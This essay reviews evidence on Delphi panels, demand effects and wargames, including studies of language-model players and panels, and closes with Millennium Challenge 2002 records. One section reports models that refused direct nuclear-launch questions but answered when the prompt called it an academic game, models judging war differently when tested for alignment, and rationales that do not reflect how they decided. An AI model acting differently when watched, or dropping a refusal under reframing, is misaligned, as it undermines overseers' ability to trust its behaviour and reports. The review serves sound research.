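
The false-feedback experiments confirm Sackman's point about suggestion. But his recommendation depends on whether Delphi does worse than the alternatives, and it mostly does not. Rowe and Wright's *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* reviewed the studies that compared them. Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages of individual answers in 12 studies and less accurate in 2, with 2 ties. They did better than traditional meetings in 5 studies and worse in 1, with 2 ties and 1 study in which the better method depended on the task.

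The 12 to 2 score counts only which method did better, and some of Delphi's wins were slight. In five of the twelve, accuracy rose significantly over the rounds, although two of those papers may describe the same data. In another five, Delphi was better more often than not, or by a margin too small to rule out chance. The last two found an advantage only under certain conditions. These results support the claim by Sackman's critics that Delphi usually helps, but it is reasonable to question how much.

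Rowe and Wright cite an experiment by Parenté and colleagues in which repeated rounds made Delphi panels better at predicting when an event would happen but no better at predicting whether it would. Panels on AI risk often have to answer the second kind of question, such as whether a catastrophe will occur within five years. This is only one experiment, but it is a reason not to assume that an advantage in predicting dates and quantities extends to questions about whether an event will happen.

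The effect of the rounds also depended on expertise. Jolson and Rossow asked naval personnel and staff of a computing company, in separate panels, to estimate almanac figures. Each panel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in its own field and less accurate on other questions. Hardly anyone is an expert on everything a wide-ranging panel has to judge, such as the 24 kinds of risk in the 2026 Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. On this evidence, the rounds might make such a panel more accurate on some items and less accurate on others.

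In *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques* (1978), one of the two studies that went against Delphi, Boje and Murnighan gave groups of 3, 7 and 11 people four problems and three attempts at each, with written feedback between attempts. Rowe and Wright report from the version published in 1982 that the Delphi groups became less accurate on three of the four problems, and that group size made no significant difference. They add that Boje and Murnighan, like Parenté and colleagues, had control groups who answered again without feedback, and that feedback seemed useless or harmful by comparison. Dalkey found the opposite. Given these mixed results, the safest reading is that showing people a bare statistic has a small benefit, which varies with the task and the people.

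### Laboratory panels and real ones

Rowe and Wright warn that most of these experiments tested a simplified Delphi. In the classical version, the convener recruits specialists and begins with an open round in which they say which issues matter. Panellists whose answers lie far from the rest then explain their reasoning. In the laboratory, students usually answer fixed questions, see an average and answer again, often without exchanging any reasons. Rowe and Wright consider the possibility that the studies tested too many different techniques to reveal much about Delphi itself. They prefer the more favourable view that researchers can learn what works from the variations, but they admit that future studies may overturn the lessons.

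Testing Delphi on students rather than specialists could bias the results for or against it. A student who doesn't know the diameter of Jupiter will sensibly move toward the average guess, but that average comes from people who don't know it either. Specialists have something to lose by changing their answers, but they can also learn more from one another's arguments. Rowe and Wright suspect that using naive panellists has made the method look worse than it is. Using them probably also exaggerates how readily panellists conform, although Tolon's mathematicians are a reason not to count on that.

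Students may be reasonable substitutes for experts on Delphi panels, or expertise may matter less than expected. OBrien reviewed studies that put the same questions to experts and non-experts. In one, a panel of 26 specialists in communications and related fields and a panel of 25 housewives gave remarkably similar forecasts about communication services in the home. In another, Welty repeated a Delphi on how technology would change American values. The original panel had 58 senior scientists and science administrators, and Welty used 192 engineering students and later 43 sociology students. He found no significant differences. The one clear exception was an experiment in health planning, in which experts wrote considerably better plans than consumers did.

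This agreement supports applying the results of student experiments to expert panels, but it should also worry sponsors who pay for those panels. Comparing the two groups' answers can't show whether their forecasts are accurate, since both groups may be wrong about American values in the year 2000.

### Accuracy or agreement

Nearly every Delphi study finds that answers converge. Dalkey noticed that panels accepted the results more readily than a consensus reached by discussion, and that the systematic procedure gave the results an "air of objectivity" that might be spurious. Both features appeal to sponsors, but wrong results can have them too.

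Agreement can arise even among people who know nothing about the subject. In *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, Birko, Dove and Özdemir simulated a three-round Delphi in which the experts' first ratings, on a ten-point scale, were random. In later rounds, each expert moved toward the average of the nearest cluster of opinion by an adjustable fraction, from zero (no change) to one (all the way to the average). The researchers then calculated the level of agreement using nine common measures.

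Conformity made a large difference to seven of the nine consensus measures. The proportion of pairs of experts who gave identical ratings varied by 48 percentage points depending on how readily the experts conformed. The simulated experts had no knowledge for the rounds to draw out. The interquartile range, the gap between the first and third quartiles, is a common measure of consensus and was one of the two that conformity barely affected, but it was also the most sensitive to the number of experts on the panel. A convener who picks a measure after seeing the results could probably find one that shows the level of agreement the sponsor wants.

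Forty years earlier, Scheibe and colleagues had suggested a better approach, in which the convener checks whether the pattern of answers has stopped changing instead of whether the panel agrees. On one transport goal, the equivalent of 6 of the 21 participants (29%) changed their rating between the first two rounds, and 2 (10%) between the next two. The researchers observed that about 15% of people shifted even when they already held the most popular view, so they treated any change below that level as noise and called the second result stable. Under this rule, a panel split into two firm camps would count as finished, and the report would still show the split. The rule can't detect whether a stable answer is correct, as the case of the misled officers shows, but it removes the convener's reason to keep going until the dissenters give up.

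It is unclear how many rounds a Delphi panel should have. Rowe and Wright cite one experiment in which quality improved up to the fourth round and then levelled off, and another in which accuracy improved up to the third round and then fell. They recommend three rounds but describe the evidence as limited.

The feedback panellists get between rounds probably matters more. Rowe and Wright ran an experiment comparing panellists who answered again without feedback, panellists who saw averages, and panellists who saw one another's reasons but no averages. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but their changes tended to be toward the truth, and they improved the most over the rounds. Changes in the other two groups were larger and mostly didn't improve accuracy. Rowe and Wright conclude that pressure to fit in changes forecasts more than information does, but that information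 is more likely to improve them.

Dalkey also tested sharing reasons and found that it added nothing. He asked for explanations only from students whose answers lay in the top or bottom quarter, and questions such as the number of women marines in 1945 may have given them little to explain. His result and the finding that reasons help could both be right if reasons help only when panellists have ones worth reading. Panellists on AI risk should have many, although on that subject it is harder to tell a good argument from an eloquent one.

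In a newer experiment on panel size, Bolger and colleagues had people make a forecast, look at the opinions of groups of various sizes and then decide whether to revise it. People revised most often after seeing the smallest and largest groups, and least often after seeing medium-sized ones. But group size had no effect on how much the revisions improved the forecasts. A sponsor who pays for a larger panel may therefore get more revisions between rounds without more accuracy, and the extra revisions aren't evidence that people are learning.

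The accuracy of a Delphi panel depends a lot on where the majority starts. Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016), in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, studied anonymous groups whose members repeatedly revised their answers after seeing statistics about everyone else's, which is almost exactly how a Delphi works. The groups did poorly on tricky questions. If most people fall for a trick, a summary of their answers spreads the error to some of those who hadn't. Nobody knows yet whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is a tricky question in this sense.

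### Who drops out

Some panellists tend to drop out after each round, and Rowe and Wright point out that the effect depends on who leaves. The panel improves if the worst forecasters go, and there may be no harm if the busiest or least patient do. Rowe and Wright call this an empirical question that needs answering, and it remains largely unanswered.

The most useful evidence comes from a real Delphi with experts. Meijering and Tobi (2016), in *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, gave some experts summary statistics together with the other panellists' reasons, and gave the rest only the reasons. More experts dropped out of the group that saw the statistics. This difference alone doesn't show that experts leave when they learn they are outliers, because the ones who left may not have been outliers. They may have found the longer document tedious.

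The two groups changed their opinions by about the same amount. On one section of the questionnaire, agreement fell among the experts who saw only reasons, and Meijering and Tobi suggest that reading one another's reasons may increase disagreement. The fall could mean that the experts had learned the question was harder than they thought, though a convener contracted to deliver consensus would see it as a failure. The experts said they would rather have both kinds of feedback, but they tended to find the reasons somewhat more useful.

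Drop-out has to be quite lopsided before it changes an average much. Suppose that 70 of 100 panellists put a risk at 5% and the other 30 put it at 30%, for an average of 12.5%. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second leave, the average falls only to 11.25%. If 10% of the first group and 60% of the second leave, it falls to 9%, and the convener can still report that three quarters of the panel stayed to the end. Conveners could check how much drop-out changed their own results, since they already have the first-round answers of everyone who left.

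### What the experiments can't settle

The panellists in these experiments were mostly students or officers, and most of their questions had answers that someone could look up, unlike the chance of an AI catastrophe. Some researchers now use panels of AI systems for questions with no checkable answer, as Khan and Prithula (2025) do in *(Ψ) PSI-Delphi*, but the AI panels' answers to those questions can't be checked either.

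A larger gap is that the experimenters gave nobody a reason to want a particular result. They changed the figure that people saw and watched them follow it, which is good evidence of herding but almost no evidence on whether people favor conclusions they find comfortable. The obvious experiment would show false medians to people who hope the risk is low and to people who hope it is high, and test whether each group moves more readily toward the median it likes. If each group moved as readily toward either median, a sponsor's influence would have to come through the choice of panel, question and feedback.

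*Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes the closest thing to a test outside the laboratory, in which researchers asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions with hindsight. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many of the contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the whole project. The rounds may have made the panel more optimistic, or the contributors may have been optimistic from the start, in which case the median accurately reflected their mistaken opinion.

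## Experiments on games, facilitators and language-model players

The false-feedback experiments gave panellists a wrong number but never told them which number would please the person running the study. Other researchers have tested how people respond when they do know, looking for demand effects, which are changes in behaviour that occur because participants have guessed what the organiser wants.

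### Hints from the organiser

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth gave about 19,000 people eleven standard tasks from experimental economics, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger. They told some participants that they expected them to do more than usual, such as share more money, and told others that they expected them to do less. The two groups' average responses differed by 0.13 standard deviations, a small gap. When the researchers instead asked participants to do more or less as a favour, the gap was about 0.6 standard deviations.

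Suppose experts' estimates of some AI risk have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If experts responded as these participants did, a panel that thought its convener expected a high figure would average 2.6 points more than one that thought the convener expected a low figure. If the convener explicitly asked for a high or low figure, the gap would be 12 points. A 2.6-point gap would be hard to distinguish from random variation in a small panel, but a 12-point gap could move the average estimate across the 10% threshold that Saeri and colleagues used for catastrophe.

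For *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019), Mummolo and Peterson repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random selection of them what the researchers hoped to show. The results didn't change, and even paying people to confirm the hypothesis had no consistent effect.

These findings usefully correct the theory by suggesting that a stray hint does little harm. But they may not apply to AI risk panels. A survey respondent who wants to help the researchers will struggle to work out how, because the hypothesis is usually about a difference between two groups and he sees only his own group's questionnaire. A panellist who wants to please an AI company only has to write down a lower risk estimate. He may also work for the company or hope for another invitation, whereas the people in these studies were answering strangers.

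Besides dropping hints, facilitators decide who speaks and how to summarise what everyone said. Griffith, Fuller and Northcraft, in *Facilitator Influence in Group Support Systems* (1998), argue that people who run computer-supported meetings can affect what a group decides as well as how it decides, sometimes without intending to. In an experiment on group leaders, Leana (1985) found that groups with directive leaders discussed fewer alternatives than groups whose leaders encouraged everyone to take part. A leader has authority that a hired facilitator lacks, so the effect may be weaker in a workshop. An inexpensive experiment could test this by giving similar groups the same AI scenario and facilitators who hope for opposite conclusions.

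### Games designed as experiments

An experimental wargame is a simplified game that many groups play while the designers vary one condition at a time, which allows comparisons that a single wargame can't. *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) describes an online game of this kind. Three players each lead a country, choose military and economic actions from a fixed set, and trade and negotiate by text chat in a world with nuclear weapons. Fixed rules settle every outcome, so no adjudicator's opinion can affect a move. The designers' opinions still determine which actions exist and what they do, but these are the same for every group.

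SIGNAL had thousands of players, but three of them were rarely on the website at once, so team members went on "play duty", logging in when somebody was waiting for a game. As a result, one of the three leaders in a public game might have known what the researchers were looking for. The effect on the research was probably limited, because most of the sessions recorded for it used paid participants.

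*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, reports on the International Crisis Wargame, which had 580 players. Some teams had a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system was vulnerable. Fear of being hacked gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Confidence in their own hack was more dangerous, because it encouraged attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

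Such games are good at showing how a change in the scenario affects play. They have so far revealed less about the effect of players' backgrounds, which sponsors choose when they decide whom to invite. Whetzel and colleagues collected demographic information alongside players' moves, but their paper is about building the game and doesn't compare different kinds of players. Whether AI company managers would play a crisis differently from regulators is therefore still mostly a matter of opinion.

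### Experts and language models in the same crisis

Some researchers now replace the people entirely with language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model has no career to protect and no sponsor to impress, but using one may not solve the whole problem.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which Schneider also worked on, is the most careful comparison of human and language-model players. Its human players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams. In the scenario, a US aircraft carrier group meets a crowd of small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. Each team advises the president on how to respond and on the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, the weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team must deal with China's reaction. The teams could choose from 21 actions across the two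 moves.

The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and China's attitude. Only China's attitude changed what the experts did. But with 48 teams, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect of accuracy or training.

They then gave the same material to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now several generations old. They simulated 80 games for each set-up, with a single model writing the conversation of a whole six-person team and then its decision. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. "About as often" means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, which is a lenient test with so few human teams.

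The remaining differences were systematic. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to fire on the Chinese vessels and to let the weapon work fully automatically. A sponsor who wanted a more warlike result could have got one by choosing GPT-3.5, without biasing the scenario's wording.

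Instructions also had some unexpected effects. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. When the researchers added these priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, perhaps because the first priority outweighed the last.

The simulated team members also agreed with one another far too much. Lamparth and colleagues write that the discussions "maintain a farcical harmony", and that giving players extreme traits, such as making them all pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference. A simulated panel of AI optimists and pessimists could fail in the same way, with ten members who have different biographies but all give the same opinion.

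### What a persona changes

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) reports that personas made a very large difference to the outcome. Its software, Snow Globe, lets models play the leaders of two invented countries that both want the same province, while another model narrates what happens. The researchers gave each leader either a "dove" persona, whose goal was to avoid war at all costs, or a "hawk" persona, whose goal was to get its way even if that required a war. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 games between two doves, 4 of 20 between a dove and a hawk, and 14 of 20 between two hawks.

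Hogan and Brennen present this as evidence against Lamparth and colleagues, but the two results are easy to reconcile. Lamparth and colleagues described the players' characteristics, while Hogan and Brennen specified their preferences, so a hawk who went to war after being told that war was acceptable was following an instruction. Hogan and Brennen also caution against relying on the raw probabilities.

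League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found the same effect by accident. They put language models in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and expected escalation because earlier work had found so much of it. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had seen tactical nuclear weapons used in 95% of his simulations. But League and Dawson's players kept finding ways out of the crisis, even after one of the states, Red, received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers then gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

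League and Dawson attribute escalation to the goals a designer writes into the game. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue instead that models escalate because their training text contains a lot of deterrence theory and few examples of backing down. League and Dawson concede that they ran each version too few times to tell which explanation is right. Their players could also make any move they liked, while Payne's chose from a menu, and this difference may have affected the results as much as the objective did.

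Either way, the designer determined the result, either by writing the objective, if League and Dawson are right, or by using a model trained on that text, if Panda and Reddie are right.

Smaller choices also matter, including ones few designers would expect to influence the outcome, such as the working language. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, a 2026 experiment, fixed nine rounds of a nuclear crisis in advance and asked nine models to decide the tenth, so that only the language of the prompt varied. Some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which also cites work showing that rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changes the decisions.

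*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* also shows that a model's behaviour depends heavily on what it is told the exercise is for. Several models refused to answer a direct question about launching nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when the prompt described the decision as a move in an academic game. The title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) states a related finding. Both results look a lot like demand effects. A designer may get different behaviour by labelling a game a safety test rather than research, even if the available moves are the same.

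### A model as the adversary

Most of these games had no human players. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes one that did, run by the National Security Institute at George Mason University in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played against ChatGPT 4.0, which took the role of Russia. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform with a naval escort in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, and the allies had to decide how to respond over five turns.

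In an earlier game, in 2023, the institute had a human team and an AI team each handle a Taiwan crisis. The new game tested whether a model could be a convincing opponent. Its designers wrote a prompt that assigned weights to Russian institutions, with the largest going to the Putin regime. The prompt also included a penalty for escalation, calculated as the average of the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and domestic unrest.

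The AI playing Russia was good at making trouble. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, complained to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged video of the boarding. The allies split over whether to press on or hold back. But the AI never made a nuclear threat or did anything disproportionate, and the four Russia specialists who reviewed the game found it more logical and measured than the Kremlin.

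Wolfe offers two likely reasons for the models' restraint. Models are trained on a lot of theoretical writing, which may incline them to tidy, rational behaviour, and the escalation penalty "inherently rewarded caution". The penalty matters more for judging the result. If a defence ministry concluded from this five-turn game that Russia would keep a crisis below the level of open war, that conclusion would partly reflect what the designers already believed and had built into the game through the penalty.

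Wolfe suggests that future prompts should include thresholds for humiliation, threats to the regime's survival and a profile of the leader's appetite for risk. These additions might well make the game more realistic, but they would also make the AI Russia more aggressive, and someone would have to decide how much more. An expert who plays Putin also has to judge how aggressive to be, but he does so each turn, and the other players can ask him about it afterwards.

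The game had no human team playing Russia for comparison, so the attachés and specialists could only judge whether the AI's behaviour was plausible. They caught some clear errors, including favourable terms for natural gas exports to Poland, which buys no liquefied gas from Russia. But experts are likely to find an opponent plausible when it does what they expect, which weakens the test.

### Panels of models

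Language models can also serve as panelists in a Delphi study. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave five copies of a model different expert personas, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, and had a sixth copy act as the convener. The panel goes through the usual Delphi rounds, giving reasons as well as figures. The aim is to estimate risks that nobody can measure directly, which takes months with a human panel.

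Lorenz and Fritz tested language-model panels on three published benchmarks that record how often various AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. They hid one agent's score, showed the panel the others and asked it to estimate the missing figure. Estimates from panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the actual scores. Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. This advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the models were evidently using prior information about each agent.

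This is good evidence that models can estimate one AI system's performance from that of others. It is weaker evidence for a Delphi of models, because the panellists answered only once and received no feedback. The task is also very different from estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, for which there is no list of similar cases with known outcomes.

For questions without known answers, Lorenz and Fritz compared the models with human experts. In one study they repeated, two human panels had estimated the chance that someone would succeed in making malware with the help of AI models of varying ability. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from the first human panel by 5.0 points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6, so the GPT-5.1 panel must have differed from the second human panel by at least 11.6. The Opus panel gave higher estimates, 12.8 points from the first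 human panel, so a sponsor could have honestly reported quite different results depending on which of the four panels it chose.

The personas made little difference. In a second study, on ransomware, Lorenz and Fritz measured how far apart the panellists' estimates were when only the persona changed and when only the model changed.

| What differed between panellists | Gap in first round (points) | Gap after feedback (points) |
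|---|---|---|
| Persona, on the same model | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Model, with the same persona | 4.8 | 4.4 |

After one round of feedback, five "experts" running on the same model were half a point apart. Reading that as consensus would be the mistake Dalkey warned about in 1969, except that these panellists had hardly disagreed to begin with. Lorenz and Fritz recognise this and advise treating the first-round spread and the disagreement between models as better signs of uncertainty. The choice of model had the largest effect on the results, but a summary for busy readers could easily omit it.

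### Decision laundering

Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that nobody should use a wargame involving language models to inform planning, policy or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit. A safety case is a documented argument that the system is safe for that use. The paper lists five ways such games fail: decision laundering, adjudication opacity, role collapse, escalation-through-adjudication and failure of strategic imagination.

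Decision laundering is the problem that bears most directly on sponsors. The phrase plays on money laundering and presumably describes a choice that looks like a finding after it has been run through a simulation. Suppose an AI company wants to know whether the public would forgive it after an accident. Its staff write a persona for "the public" that values convenience and trusts apologies, run the game 200 times and report that the company recovered in 80% of runs. The percentage is accurate, but a board member who sees only that number will not know that the staff largely determined it when they wrote the persona.

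People also use ordinary wargames to make decisions look better supported than they are, and Rubel complained about games said to have "demonstrated" something. Language models make this easier because they produce many runs, which look like statistical evidence, and appear to have no stake in the result. With a hand-picked panel of retired executives, people are more likely to ask who chose the players.

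Adjudication may be the weakest point. Matlin observes that in these games a model's words can determine both what an actor attempts and what then happens. In Snow Globe, the model that runs the game writes a story about how the players' plans turn out. Hogan and Brennen found that adding the instruction "Include unexpected consequences" made these stories more realistic, but nobody can say how likely each consequence was. If a human adjudicator sets a difficulty of 15 on a twenty-sided die, a player can argue that it should have been 11, but a story gives players no number to dispute.

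The use of language models in adjudication has moved beyond research prototypes. According to War Room (2026), a few seminars at the US Army War College used them to speed up adjudication in the last academic year. A slightly odd ruling seems to pose little risk for students learning to make decisions, since it still gives them something to respond to. It would matter more if a planner later cited the game's outcome.

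Role collapse presumably covers cases like the simulated teams that agreed about everything. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, goes further and objects to removing human preferences at all. She points out that a model never comes to an exercise with a grudge against the facilitator or a fondness for another player, while real crises are full of such feelings. She is surely right about rivalries between the people playing a cabinet. But a grudge against the facilitator seems to reflect the particular session more than how wars work, so some of the human influence she would preserve is what makes exercises hard to trust.

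### The case for model runs

Supporters can accept most of these criticisms and still prefer models, because human exercises have the same faults in a form that nobody can examine. Unlike a prompt, a facilitator's tone of voice leaves no record. League and Dawson point out that human players' backgrounds, moods and adjudicators are all extremely hard to control, and that doing so would take more games than even a well-funded programme could run. Hogan and Brennen ran 60 games to compare three sets of personas, which would not be feasible with 60 pairs of ministers.

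Repeated runs can even produce something like R₀, the uninfluenced result that human exercises never reveal. A researcher can run a panel of models whose instructions mention that an AI company is paying, run it again with a campaign group paying, and run it a third time with no sponsor. The differences would measure how far the models' answers shift toward a sponsor, but not how far people's answers would. The run with no sponsor would still depend on the choice of model and the wording of the question.

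On one ransomware question in Lorenz and Fritz's study, both model panels gave much lower figures than the human experts. The question asked how large a payment is once a victim pays. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and a typical payment of $550,000, and four of the five panellists in each panel had started from the two figures multiplied together, $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found this by reading the panellists' reasoning, then reworded the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1 then stayed within 6% of the human median throughout, while Opus 4.1 started close to the median but rose to 1.7 times the median for the most capable AI.

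The ambiguity was real and they were right to fix it, but they looked for it because the models disagreed with the humans. A convener who looks for ambiguities only when he dislikes an answer, and stops when he likes it, will correct genuine mistakes and still end up with biased results. With models, he can easily rerun a question twenty times in an afternoon, whereas a human panel would notice the repetition by the third time.

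Written reasons are also a less reliable guide to how people and models reach their answers than they seem. Lorenz and Fritz sorted the explanations of human and machine panellists into eleven patterns of reasoning. After they controlled for panel and question, the patterns explained only about 2% more of the variation in the estimates. In the George Mason game, the rationales from the AI playing Russia mostly described what a move achieved and didn't explain why the model had chosen it over the alternatives. Wolfe attributes this to the prompt, which didn't ask for that comparison. A better prompt might get one, but it would still be text the model produced on request, not a record of how it reached the decision.

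People don't always disclose what influenced them either. The human experts in the ransomware study moved toward their panel's average much as the models did, but they seldom mentioned it in their reasons, while the models often did. People can, however, answer questions afterwards. Panda and Reddie, writing in War on the Rocks, consider the discussion after a game essential, because much of a game's value lies in how and why players reached their decisions. A player can admit in that discussion that he held back because his boss was present. A model won't have held back for that reason, but it may have done so because of a line in the prompt, and the person who wrote the line may not be there to ask.

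## Case records from defence wargaming

Unlike anyone in those experiments, people in military wargames sometimes stand to lose a budget or a promotion because of the result. A few of these games have left records detailed enough to trace who changed what, and why. The most complete records are of Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million exercise that the US military held partly to test a new way of fighting.

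### Millennium Challenge 2002

US Joint Forces Command, which worked on how the army, navy, air force and marines could fight together, ran the exercise that July and August on the orders of Congress. It involved 13,500 service members, some in the field and some at computers. The exercise mainly tested "rapid decisive operations", in which American forces would use better information to finish in weeks a war that would otherwise take months. In the scenario, set in 2007, Blue played the United States and Red played a rogue general who controlled part of a country on the Gulf.

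Both sides had strong opinions before play began. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), which draws on interviews with most of the senior officials involved, describes the command and the Pentagon as determined to validate the concepts behind Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's plans for a high-technology military. Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who led Red, thought those concepts were dangerous and set out to expose their weaknesses by winning.

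Van Riper also had a grievance from the command's 2001 exercise, in which the white cell told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The command then told Congress that the exercise had corroborated its concepts. When Van Riper complained, he got a promise that the next exercise would be honest and allow free play. General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, repeated in public that Red could win. According to DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, he expected some of the things under test to fail but most to work.

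*Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), written within weeks of the events, quotes the command's own analysis plan. The plan defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising the concept, and did not include rejecting it. According to the National Security Archive (2024), the Pentagon took eleven years to answer a request for the report and then released only part of it.

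Blue opened with an ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper assumed that Blue would attack however he replied, so he struck first. Red fired missiles from the ground, from commercial ships and from aircraft flying low with their radios silent, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. By Zenko's account, 19 ships sank, including the aircraft carrier, and Van Riper remembered it taking five or ten minutes. A later retelling in Just Security puts the number of ships at 16.

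Zenko writes that Kernan told the white cell to refloat the ships. In Van Riper's report, the decision looks more like a new ruling. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had judged the damage ship by ship, but the white cell ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship. Van Riper says the white cell reached this figure by working backwards from the ships Blue needed to carry on.

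The white cell intervened many more times. The table gives some of the decisions Van Riper listed, with the reasons he says he heard or inferred.

| What Red did or wanted to do | What the white cell decided | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mine the Gulf and fire on arriving ships before the official start | Refused | Blue could not rewrite its orders in time |
| Attack at night | Red could not start major attacks between 9 pm and 9 am | Too few staff to run the game around the clock |
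| Use nerve gas if Blue invaded the mainland | Refused | Out of character for Red's general |
| Hold four disputed islands | Red's troops on two islands surrendered | Blue could not muster enough force against all four |
| Keep Red's general hidden | The white cell wrote in his location each day until Blue killed him | Blue had failed to find him |

New reasons for the ban on chemical weapons emerged over time. Van Riper disputes the first, because the exercise's own designers had given him a character who would use nerve gas if Blue invaded. Three days later, Red's chief of staff asked again and was told that Blue's proper response was too secret for an exercise at that level of classification. In September, Kernan told reporters that the transport planes were available for only 36 hours, so Blue couldn't have waited for a contaminated landing zone to clear. This third reason is the most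 convincing, though it is unrelated to how an enemy general would behave.

From 29 July the exercise director sent orders directly to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Red's commander, Van Riper, who soon stepped down. One order was for Red to switch on its air-defence radars and absorb the expected strikes. If the strikes didn't clear a path for Blue's landings, the white cell would turn off the surviving defences.

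One change affected a central part of the test, the command's trial of "operational net assessment". This was a database and method meant to help Blue understand how an enemy's political, economic and military systems fitted together. Blue's commander praised it for making a plan to raid a terrorist group possible. According to Van Riper, the plan relied on information that special-forces staff in the white cell had given Blue directly, and officials linked the plan to the database afterwards.

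Blue also had weapons that didn't exist yet. It fired 67 more interceptor missiles than the country would have owned even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. Van Riper advised against drawing any conclusion from Blue's success in shooting down Red's missiles.

He notes beside each grievance how much it would distort the test, and he marks several as minor, including news broadcasts biased toward Blue and the sudden appearance of what looked like allied warships. These distinctions make the serious grievances easier to believe. He concludes that the white cell had settled the result by 31 July at the latest, and that the exercise was useful only as training.

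Joint Forces Command came close to agreeing in its 752-page final report, which the public didn't see for years. Zenko quotes the command's admission that the white cell had limited Red "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that this guaranteed a Blue victory. The command's summary of the report calls the exercise "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". Both statements could be true if earlier assessments were worse, but a busy reader would probably see only the summary.

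### The organisers' defence

A month after the exercise, General Kernan and Major General Dean Cash, who ran the command's experiments, answered the charge of rigging at a press briefing (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). They argued mainly that the exercise served too many purposes to stop when Blue lost. It covered 11 major concepts, 27 initiatives from the joint command and 46 from the individual services. Thousands of troops were waiting in North Carolina and California, and the war in Afghanistan needed the same ships and planes. If play had ended with Red's attack, the troops would have gone home without practising the landings they had come for.

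This is a good reason to refloat the ships, but a weaker reason to treat what followed as a test, because the white cell could have recorded Blue's defeat as the result and run the remaining days as training. An AI company would face the same problem if it used one afternoon to train its crisis team, test its response plan and reassure its board. If the plan collapsed in the first ten minutes, the facilitator would have to choose between keeping the test valid and continuing the session for everyone else.

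Kernan also argued that Red's victory was partly an accident of the simulation. The real ships taking part had to stay in training lanes close to the shore, and the software moved the virtual fleet to match them. Blue's ships therefore sat within sight of Red's launchers, although the navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. The organisers had also switched off the virtual ships' automatic defences because they kept firing at civilian aircraft and shipping.

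When Van Riper, a retired officer, learned that a modelling fault had stopped Blue's missiles from hitting air-launched ones, he removed every air-launched hit and scored the battle again. Only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, came off the list of losses. But this corrected for only one fault, and nobody rescored the battle with the fleet over the horizon. Blue's final victory was scripted, and Red's early one may have owed a lot to where the software put the ships, so neither result shows how the game would have gone without those influences.

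Kernan insisted that his staff "did not preconceive anything", which is hard to reconcile with the command's own final report. But he had picked Van Riper himself, and said he did so because Van Riper was controversial. Somebody who wanted an easy win from the start would have chosen a more compliant opponent. The record is consistent with Kernan sincerely wanting a tough enemy until that enemy threatened the timetable.

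The two generals also conceded more than their critics usually mention. Cash said that operational net assessment was supposed to reveal the enemy's intentions and had "obviously" failed. He could see both sides' plans and watched Blue's staff miss the coming attack, although Blue's commander had sensed it. Kernan said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, and he held back operational net assessment and "effects-based operations", the attempt to combine military force with diplomatic, economic and other pressure. Zenko reports that senior officials told the press that every major concept had been validated, so the command seems to have told different audiences different things.

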